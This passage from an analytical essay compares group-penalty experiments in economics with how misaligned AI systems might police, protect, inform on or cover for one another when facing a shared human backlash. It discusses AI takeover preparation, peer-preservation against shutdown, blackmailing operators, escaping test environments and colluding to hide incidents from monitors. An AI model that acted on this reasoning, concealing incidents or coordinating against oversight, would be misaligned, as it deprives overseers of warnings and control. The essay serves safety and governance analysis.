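John Spraggon tested these charges on groups of six people. Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, describes the game, which is based on a design he had reported in 2002. In the simplest version, each player picks a number x from 0 to 100, which represents pollution, and earns

25 − 0.002(100 − x)² − 0.3(X − 150)

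The first two terms are the player's private profit, which is highest at 100. The last term is the collective charge, where X is the sum of all six numbers.

A player who cuts from 100 to 25 gives up 11.25 in profit but lowers their own charge by 0.3 × 75, or 22.5, so they come out ahead by 11.25 whatever the other five do. The best choice is 25, and if all six choose it, the total is exactly 150 and nobody pays anything. Holmstrom's problem would arise if the players divided the charge among themselves, so that each paid 0.05 per unit instead of 0.3. The best choice would then be 87.5, and the total would fall only from 600 to 525.

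Spraggon also ran a version with unequal players, in which three could choose up to 125 and three up to 75, and he varied what players knew about each other. The table gives the average group total over three sessions of each kind.

| What players knew | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the group and everyone's payoffs | 158 | 170 |
| The size of the group only | 175 | 175 |
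| Neither | 151 | 197 |

With no charge, players who cared only about profit would have produced a total of 600 in every case. Groups made most of the intended reduction from that level, and the equal players' totals were not significantly different from 150. Unequal players exceeded the limit by a statistically significant margin in two of the three conditions, though only at the 10% level. Each average comes from three sessions, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

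A group can also meet its limit in a wasteful way. If all six unequal players chose 25, the group would meet its limit of 150, but players with high cutting costs would cut too much and the others too little. Spraggon calculates that such a group would achieve 88.9% of the possible benefit.

Spraggon's earlier work compared four forms of the charge. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (Spraggon, 1998), the working paper behind the 2002 article, reports that the charge could bring groups to the target, including when chance affected the total and when players had experience. None of the four forms made every individual comply. In a separate analysis of individual choices, Spraggon (2002) classed 66.7% of players as maximizing their own payoff, 27.8% as following some other preference and 5.6% as choosing at random. His doctoral thesis, *Exogenous targeting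 instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups* (Spraggon, 1999), attributes the departures from self-interest to a concern for equity and to mistakes.

People who complied could therefore owe large sums because of what others did. In the simplest game, a player who chose 25 while the other five stayed at 100 would owe 112.5, several times the maximum private profit. That player would still have lost more by joining the others, so the incentive to comply remains, but farmers or companies seem unlikely to accept such a rule for long.

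These results were more encouraging than those of earlier experiments. Nalbantian and Schotter tested Holmstrom's all-or-nothing penalty in 1997 and concluded that groups would need costly monitoring, or competition between teams, to overcome free-riding. The form of the penalty probably explains the difference. Segerson (2022) reviews the research in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* and finds that charges proportional to pollution tend to work better than fixed ones, because players facing them don't have to guess what the others will do.

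### When players can talk

Members of a real group can make plans together. In *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006) let players discuss the charge. Discussion made fixed fines more efficient, as would be expected if players had mainly needed assurance that others would comply. But when the charge turned into a subsidy once pollution fell below the limit, players who could talk cut pollution too much.

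Spraggon's game shows why they would. If all six players choose 25, each earns 13.75. If they agree to choose 0, each earns only 5 in private profit but collects a subsidy of 45, for a total of 50. The regulator pays 270 for reductions that cost more than they are worth. Players who cooperate this way benefit at the regulator's expense, much as companies can use a joint safety program to keep out rivals. According to Segerson's review, a proportional charge with a correctly chosen limit and no subsidy avoids this when chance plays no part, because players who meet the limit have no charge left to reduce.

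Talk matters even more when the penalty is too small to make individuals comply on their own. *Nonpoint source pollution* (Sarr, Bchir and colleagues, 2016) tested such a penalty on 192 students in groups of eight. Each unit of pollution did 52 points of damage, but each player paid only an eighth of that, 6.5 points, for every unit the group emitted over its limit. The ten parties are in a similar position, since they bear the whole loss together but each bears little of it.

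With no charge, a player who cared only about profit would choose 21 units. The small charge lowers this to 19, but the group does best if each player chooses 8. Players acting alone would therefore barely respond to the penalty, and only cooperation could bring the group's total down to the limit of 64.

Some groups could exchange written messages for three minutes before the fifth round and every four rounds after that. Their agreements weren't binding, but players in these groups still reduced their pollution. The reductions were smaller when each player had to pay 200 points for a discussion, about a fifth of what a player earned in a round of full cooperation.

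Other groups voted on whether to hold a discussion. If at least five of the eight players agreed, everyone could take part, but only those who had voted yes paid. This gave players a reason to vote no and let others pay, and groups were less likely to approve a discussion when it was expensive. Groups that approved one cut pollution about as much as groups that talked for free. When the discussion was cheap, the players who voted for it also polluted less, so a yes vote was some indication that a player was willing to cooperate.

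The result is encouraging for self-policing in small groups, since talk alone got people to do what the penalty could not, but it may not hold in larger ones. Sarr, Cochard and Rozan (2021) varied group size and found that larger groups cooperated less under the same kind of charge. The experimenters could bring groups closer to the best outcome by reducing what a cooperative player lost when others did not cooperate.

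Players may also respond differently when pollution harms them directly. *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) tested this case and found that a charge on total pollution was very efficient and a group fine fairly efficient. A charge combined with a subsidy left overall social welfare lower than it was without regulation. Chemical companies are more like the players in the other experiments, since a toxic release at one plant does not directly harm its rivals.

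### From the laboratory to farms and fisheries

Most of these players were students, but researchers have run similar games with farmers, gold miners and villagers in several countries. Most of those games offered the group a reward instead of threatening a penalty. Segerson's review reports broadly similar results, including difficulty coordinating when the reward was fixed. Groups did better when they had good leaders, could talk openly and had some say in the rules. They also did better when the first targets were easy, which gave members time to learn to trust each other.

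Real-world collective penalties are most common in fishing. A regulator may set a limit for a whole fleet, for example on the sea turtles that Hawaiian swordfish boats catch by accident, and close the fishery when the fleet reaches it. Each boat has a reason to catch as many fish as it can before the others use up the limit. In a North Pacific trawl fishery, owners had more reason to manage their catch when the regulator gave quotas to cooperatives instead of setting one limit for the fleet. A smaller group that can organize itself seems to respond better to a shared limit, which fits the contrast between INPO and the chemical association.

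For whole industries, Segerson finds evidence of free-riding but also cases where a collective threat worked. Some companies had enough at stake to meet the target, while others did little, as Lenox found for Responsible Care.

Players in the pollution experiments could not hide pollution or identify and fine a culprit, which are two of the responses that matter most for a shared reputation. Hiding was impossible because the experimenter always knew the total. A regulator who samples river water is in a similar position, but the public learns of many industrial failures only if somebody reports them. Players could only change their own conduct and, in some versions, try to persuade others. Millock and Salanié (1997), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Regulation When Polluters Might Cooperate*, analyzed how polluters might monitor each other to keep an agreement going, but only in theory.

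### Language models that share a resource

The best-known game of this kind for language models is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five copies of a model play people who fish in the same lake and talk between catches. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. Each can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the lake has only 50 tonnes the next month, and a second catch of that size would empty it.

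Most models destroyed the resource, and even the most successful kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues traced many of the failures to models that didn't work out how their catch would affect the group later. Models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Communication also helped, as it did for the students. These failures seem to have come more from poor reasoning than from selfishness, and 2024 models reasoned much worse than current ones.

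Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation, however. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. The models could choose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Some conventional models sustained high contributions. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, often free-rode. A model that calculates its payoff more carefully will find that it can gain by letting others contribute, as a self-interested person would.

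Neither game has outsiders who impose a collective penalty. In GovSim, the players lose because they have used up the fish, so they can avoid the loss only by fishing less. In the public goods game, members punish particular players whose contributions they can see. A model in these games has no chance to hide another model's failure from people who would punish the whole group for it.

### Shielding another model

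In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave models ordinary tasks in which they came across people's plans to shut down another model. Nobody told the models to protect it, but some sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, and they were more likely to do so when the other model had been cooperative in the past.

A model that protects its peers is bad at policing them. But the tests do not show that models would shield a peer whose conduct endangered their own future, because the models had no such stake in the outcome. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, some agents did act against what their fellow agents were doing, though the objections OpenAI quoted did not mention a backlash.

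None of these experiments with language models includes a penalty that all AI systems would share. To test this directly, researchers would tell models that people will restrict every AI system if one causes an incident, and would let them see another model preparing to cause one. They could compare how often models intervened, reported the other model, kept quiet or helped hide its preparations, with and without the shared penalty.

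Even that test would have a serious limitation. Students in economics experiments are usually paid according to their score, so they have their own reason to care about the result, but a model playing a fisher gains nothing from its catch. It may pursue a high score because the instructions describe one, or cooperate because its training data included many stories in which overfishing ends badly. It may also recognize the situation as a test and behave as it expects the researchers to want.

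Role-played games can still show whether a model understands that its own conduct affects a shared outcome, whether it can negotiate and keep an agreement, and how its behavior changes when sanctions become available. A model that repeatedly fails to see the consequences of its catch would probably have trouble policing anyone. But a model that plays the game well has shown only that it can cooperate under those instructions. Whether a misaligned AI would cooperate to protect its own aims depends on what those aims are, which a game that assigns aims cannot reveal.

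## What the evidence implies for misaligned AIs facing one human backlash

No experiment has shown how a misaligned AI would act if another system's failure endangered both of them. The idea that it would police the other system depends on four premises:

1. When one AI system causes a serious incident, people restrict AI systems as a class.
2. The restrictions hinder the aims of every misaligned system.
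3. Misaligned systems can observe and influence one another.
4. Preventing a peer's incident costs a system less than it expects to lose from the backlash.

Even if all four are true, a system might prefer to help hide an incident, which can be cheaper than preventing it.

Several writers have described something like a shared reputation among AI systems. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found that one AI's failure lowers people's opinion of others. The blogger titotal, in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), argues that a failed attack by one AI could bring a crackdown on the rest. None of them draws on evidence from chemical plants, reactors or banks, so applying that evidence to AI systems is a further inference. It is weakest where AI systems differ most from companies.

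### Whether people blame AI systems as a class

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, some participants read a news story about an algorithm in Arkansas that had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of care, while others read the same story about a person. The first group then rated how likely a different algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated a different person. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap. Longoni and colleagues found that people see algorithms as more alike than people are, and that this belief explained most of the difference.

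Deliberate wrongdoing has a similar effect. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described an assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. When participants read that the assistant was a chatbot, they thought worse of chatbot assistants in general, and when they read that it was human, they thought worse of human assistants by about as much. In a second experiment, which named the assistant Ezal and asked participants to judge AIs or humans as a whole, the misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs but not of humans. Four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) also found that people generalize more from an AI's error than from a human's, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes.

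These experiments measured opinions about short stories, and a lower opinion of AI is much weaker than support for shutting it down. Longoni and colleagues did find that people were less willing to apply for public benefits after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. But blame may weaken as AI becomes more common. The Week's *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (2025) describes research in which people forgave algorithms more readily, and judged humans more harshly, when algorithms were the usual way of doing a task.

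In 2026, OpenAI responded narrowly to one incident and more broadly to another. The day before it acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a separate incident in which an unreleased model had escaped its restricted test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model, according to Axios. After the break-in, The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports, the company stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, which would also have affected models that had no part in the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources into safety work.

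By mid-September the response had spread beyond OpenAI. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reports that the two rival companies' CEOs wanted the whole field to slow down. Google then disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the incidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had "fueled a call" for slower development, which Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed.

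Protesters had marched in San Francisco against the AI race on 11 July, before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the incidents were not the only cause. The restrictions were also mild. OpenAI's pause was short and voluntary, and it applied only to new models. People seem to judge AI systems as a group, but it would probably take a more harmful incident to make them restrict the whole group for long.

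### Whether a backlash would hurt every system

A general shutdown would hinder almost any aim a misaligned system might have, but a ban on training new models could protect existing systems from replacement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that AIs able to improve themselves will probably fear more capable systems and avoid creating them. In this account, the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the danger from misaligned AI, and to align an improved version with its own aims. An AI that recognizes the danger before it can solve the alignment problem has a reason not to improve itself.

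Such a system might welcome a backlash that stopped AI development, much as a chemical company can gain customers when an accident closes a competitor's plant. It would then have no reason to prevent the incident that caused the backlash. A reader's comment on the online essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a simulation exercise in which misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligent ones because they did not expect to be able to control them. One exercise is very weak evidence about real systems, but it illustrates why misaligned AIs may disagree about which restrictions are bad for them.

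### How long a misaligned AI needs people's tolerance

The main difference between a chemical company and a misaligned AI is how long each needs the public to tolerate it. A company expects to operate for decades and will need permits, customers and neighbors who do not try to close it down. A misaligned AI may need people's tolerance only until they replace it, or until it has enough power to pursue its aims without their permission.

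In the earlier example from Tirole's model, an opportunist who gave the next period a weight of 0.9 would cheat only for a gain of more than 4.5. A system with only a 20% chance of running in the next period would give that period a weight of at most 0.2, so it would cheat for any gain above 1.

A misaligned AI that expects human backlash to matter to it only for a short time can be careless or careful, depending on why the time is short. If it expects people to replace it next month, it has little to lose from a backlash next year. But if it expects to become powerful enough to ignore people, a backlash before then could stop it from ever getting there, so it may be extremely careful in the meantime and may try to restrain any reckless peer that could draw attention to it.

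This second system's good record would be much weaker evidence of future behavior than a well-run nuclear operator's, even if the two looked alike from the outside. The operator will still need insurance and a regulator's approval next year, while the AI's reason for behaving well could disappear without any visible change. If its peers understood this, they would also have less reason to trust any agreement with it.

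### Whether misaligned systems would work together

AI systems will probably resemble one another. Training an advanced model costs far more than running another copy, so developers may run many copies of a few models. Competitors also tend to copy methods that have worked, and may use existing models to help build new ones. Misaligned systems might therefore have similar aims and predict one another well. In that case, they could all hold back until they could act together, leaving people no early failure to learn from.

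However, similar methods do not guarantee similar aims. Developers train models for different tasks on different data, which could give the models different unintended goals. Humans are very similar and still fail to cooperate, and even exact copies of an AI may come into conflict if each wants something for itself, such as its own survival or more computing power.

AIs with different aims could also ally against people. They might understand one another better than people understand them, and they could negotiate much faster. People would then join the bargaining late or not at all. European powers hated and fought one another, yet they divided much of Africa among themselves at the expense of the people who lived there.

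The same history supports the opposite view. Colonial powers often fought each other over territory, and they recruited local peoples as allies. For some Native American peoples, the choice of ally seems to have mattered a great deal. Some misaligned AIs might likewise be willing to side with people against other AIs. But colonized peoples rarely ended up better off by playing the powers against each other, so rivalries among AIs would not mean that people could control the result.

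An alliance would not necessarily make its members safer for people. The New York banks used their association to prevent failures, but also to protect themselves from competitors. Allied AIs would have a reason to stop a member from causing a visible incident, and an equally strong reason to keep quiet if one happened. Keeping quiet also takes less coordination than policing, because each system only has to do nothing. Misaligned AIs that were only moderately good at cooperating would therefore probably manage to keep quiet about one another before they could police one another.

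### Visibility, sanctions, numbers and exit

The groups that policed themselves well could see what their members were doing. By contrast, OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, although the July break-in showed that this isolation can fail. Some AI systems see much of what others do because people assigned them to monitor it, but people can change that arrangement.

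Misaligned AIs also may not know which other AIs are misaligned, whereas every chemical company knew who its competitors were. A misaligned AI has to hide its aims from people, and it will usually hide them from other AIs too, because an aligned AI could report it.

Sanctions are even harder for misaligned AIs. The Clearing House could withhold emergency loans, and INPO, the nuclear institute, could turn to a regulator. An AI that attacked a reckless peer might cause the incident it wanted to prevent. It could report the peer to humans instead, but that might start the backlash, because misaligned AIs have no authority that would quietly deal with one of them and leave the others alone.

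INPO and the Clearing House also had few members, whereas there are very many AI agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. If most agents run on a few models, there are far fewer distinct parties, and a model with millions of copies resembles the large member that Olson expected to bear most of the cost of a common good. But once a developer publishes a model, anyone can run and modify it. Matias and Zhang also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A group cannot expel agents that run on published models, and one of them could cause an incident whatever the other members did.

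A company can leave its trade association, but an AI cannot stop being an AI, so it can only try to persuade people to judge it separately. A careful chemical company could do this by submitting to a strict audit, but an effective audit would expose a misaligned AI. Reliable tests would therefore help aligned systems escape the collective penalty and leave misaligned ones subject to it. If the tests were weak, a misaligned system could separate itself from its peers without becoming any safer, as a careless company could through advertising.

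### The ten parties as AI systems

Two changes to the earlier example of ten parties show how these differences affect a system's incentives. As before, each party has a 10% chance of causing an incident in any year, every incident costs each party 10, and care costs 2 a year. But now each party has only some chance, s, of still running when the penalty falls. Each party also counts the losses of m systems as its own, including itself, because they share its goal. Care then saves it

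0.1 × 10 × s × m = s × m

A party takes care if s × m is more than 2.

| Situation | s | m | Yearly saving from care | Takes care at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten parties | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| A system that people will probably replace first | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| One of four systems with the same goal | 1 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| One of four systems with the same goal that people will probably replace first | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | No |

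The four systems with a shared goal do not free-ride on one another, because each treats a loss to any of them as its own, but the other six still do. For the same reason, each of the four would give up as much as 4 a year to make a careless outsider careful, while a party with a separate goal would give up at most 1.

Replacing a system weakens this motive only if the new system has different aims. If a system expects its successors to share its aims, a backlash would still set back those aims after people shut it down, so s is effectively 1. People who fail to correct a model's aims from one version to the next would therefore give it a lasting reason to protect AI's reputation.

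Shared goals strengthen the case for hiding an incident by just as much. Keeping one secret spares the four systems a total loss of 40, and each counts the full 40 as its own gain. A short horizon, however, weakens the case for care more than the case for secrecy. A lone system with a 20% chance of facing the penalty will not give up 2 for care that reduces its expected loss by 0.2. Silence after an incident still reduces its expected loss by 2, and may require no sacrifice.

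The numbers are invented, so they show only the direction of each change's effect. They do suggest that how much a misaligned system fears a backlash matters less than whether other systems share its goal and whether it expects that goal to outlast it.

### Restraining a reckless peer

A patient misaligned AI has more reason to stop its peers from acting too early than to police them in any other way. titotal's simulations suggest that acting too early would be common. In the simplest one, a thousand misaligned AIs secretly prepare to take over from people, and each estimates how many years of preparation it needs. The estimates average ten years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of two years. But the most overconfident AI acts first, most often after about 3.8 years, when it is far from ready. With ten AIs, the first attempt most often comes after about 7.5 years.

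The arithmetic behind this is simple. If half of all estimates are too low, the chance that none of n systems acts too early is

(1/2)ⁿ

The probability is one in eight for three systems and about one in a thousand for ten. titotal presents these models as illustrations, and they assume that the systems make mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one AI model might all make nearly the same estimate and so behave more like a single system. This similarity, which could help AIs cooperate, would also make a premature attempt less likely.

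The remaining systems would want to prevent such an attempt because it could expose them all. titotal considers whether they might form a cartel to eliminate irrational AIs, and thinks people could well detect the cartel. A member could also gain a lot by betraying the others, and even rational members could not be sure their partners were rational. The chemical association had similar weaknesses.

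If the cartel succeeded, people would lose an important warning, because small, clumsy failures let them learn that a system is dangerous while they can still do something about it. Preventing those failures would reduce the harm from each year's incidents but leave the AIs' misaligned aims in place. Chemical companies could similarly protect their reputation without making their plants safer, but a chemical plant, unlike a misaligned AI, does not become more dangerous because its neighbors trust it.

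How much people would lose depends on whether they would have acted on the warning. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching an AI in a flagrant attempt would be convincing, while catching one that occasionally wrote insecure code would not. It doubts that even a good warning would necessarily change what people do. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that people around 2010 sometimes expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape, then lists AIs that had already done such things. The consequences of the July 2026 break-in included a pause in training and new proposals for limits, so people do sometimes act on an early failure, at least when it reaches another company's computers.

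### Systems that expect replacement

A misaligned system may also act early because it is running out of time. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that a model might make a clumsy or partial attempt if it expects people to change its values before it could succeed. Tests provide some evidence of this behavior. Examples on the book's website include AIs that tried to blackmail their operators to avoid modification, and a model related to OpenAI's o1 that tried to overwrite its successor.

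A collective penalty can hardly deter a system in this position. In the example, the system will almost certainly not be running when the penalty is imposed, so it gains almost nothing by taking care. If people respond to incidents by replacing AI systems sooner, the threat could even make matters worse. titotal thinks one attack might set off others, because the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown and see nothing to gain by waiting. The distrusted newcomers in Tirole's model reason similarly.

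But a desperate AI won't necessarily attack. A commenter on the essay about AIs and capabilities research considers a system that wants to exist in the distant future. To guarantee this by force, it would have to stop people from ever replacing it, which is roughly as hard as taking over the world. Or it could do people a favor, accept being shut down, and hope that they revive it one day. The commenter thinks it might rather rely on people, who are sentimental and at least sometimes honorable, than on an unknown and more capable AI.

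Developers might encourage this choice by promising to preserve the models they retire. But the promise would appeal only to a system that valued its own survival. As the commenter notes, a system that wanted to achieve something in the world could find a confined existence of little use.

### Informing on a peer

A misaligned AI might also report another one to people, in the hope that they will treat it as trustworthy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how people respond to the report. Suppose a system thinks that a peer will cause an incident with probability p if nobody intervenes. A report will prevent the incident, but with probability q it will alarm people so much that they impose the same backlash anyway. The backlash costs the informer 10, and people give it a reward worth r. It gains by informing if

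r > 10(q − p)

If the peer is 50% likely to cause an incident and a report has a 20% chance of bringing a backlash, the system should inform even without a reward. If the peer is only 10% likely to cause an incident and a report has a 50% chance of bringing a backlash, the system should inform only if the reward is worth more than 4. People therefore discourage informing when they respond to an early report as severely as to an actual incident.

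Reporting another system has other drawbacks for a misaligned AI. Investigators may ask how the informer knew, and discover its own aims. If the two systems share a goal, the informer also loses an ally. But if their goals are incompatible, the informer may benefit when people remove its rival. People could not take such reports on trust, because a misaligned system might accuse an aligned one for the same reason.

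*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, argues that rewards for informers would eventually fail. It compares people to children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay them from a treasure chest to inform on one another. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Misaligned AIs would also face the most pressure to collude when their work was about to give people an aligned superintelligence, because that could end their last chance to pursue their own aims.

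This is a strong objection to relying on informers to control AIs much more capable than people. It is weaker for systems that still depend on people for computing power and permission to run. Those systems can't seize the reward, so for now some of them may find it worthwhile to inform. But a policy's success with today's systems is little evidence that it will work on later ones, whose ability to take what they want may grow before people notice.

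### Keeping quiet

A misaligned AI has the same reasons for concealment as a company does. Models have also protected one another from shutdown in tests, which suggests that some would keep quiet even if they had nothing to gain or lose themselves.

Current rules would not reliably expose such silence. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, finds that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies whose systems the agents had entered, and government evaluators. Several places already required reporting, but their rules left important gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but their rules do not require an independent investigation.

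AI systems have less control over the evidence of their behavior than chemical companies had. A company kept its own records and decided which neighbors to invite on a tour. An AI's developer can record what it does, read the messages it sends to other systems and test copies of it in new situations. These advantages help only if the developer uses them, and OpenAI's existing monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the July break-in. A misaligned AI also has reason to hide incidents that its developer wants to know about, but once the developer finds out, both may want to hide them from everyone else.

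### If people respond only to the culprit

People do not have to punish AI systems collectively. If they restricted only the system that caused an incident, the others would have less reason to police it but also less reason to protect it. A system that saw another misbehave could report it without being penalized itself, as INPO could at Peach Bottom. Collective penalties have produced strong policing only under unusual conditions, so people would probably gain more from the extra reports than they lost in deterrence.

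Even a targeted response would leave other misaligned systems at risk. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's incident, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed. An incident makes people examine every AI system more closely, and that scrutiny may harm a system with hidden aims even if nobody intends to punish it. Such a system would therefore still have some motive to restrain a reckless peer or hide what the peer had done.

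The culprit is also harder to identify when it is an AI. People could blame one running copy, the model, every model with similar training, or the developer. Shutting down a single copy leaves the defect that caused the incident in all the others, while restricting every AI penalizes systems that had nothing to do with the incident. Restricting the models that share the relevant training is still a collective penalty, but it targets the likely cause. Models from other developers could then inform on those systems without expecting to share their penalty.

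Individual punishment may also deter an AI less than it deters a company. An AI that expects to be replaced soon has little to lose from being shut down, and it has no money of its own to pay damages. Targeting a misaligned AI would therefore be useful mainly for removing a dangerous system and letting people study it.

The public might accept such a response if better informed. In another of their experiments, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that different contractors had trained the algorithms, which had little in common. This lowered the rating of how likely another algorithm was to fail from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as the rating for a person. In a further experiment, the rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30 when a human would make the final decision.

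The participants accepted these differences on the researchers' word, and the public might accept a developer's word just as easily. Models from different companies can share a dangerous flaw, and a human who approves every decision without checking it provides little oversight. Independently investigating each incident could show which systems share a flaw, so that people don't punish unrelated systems or exempt a dangerous one because it has a different name.
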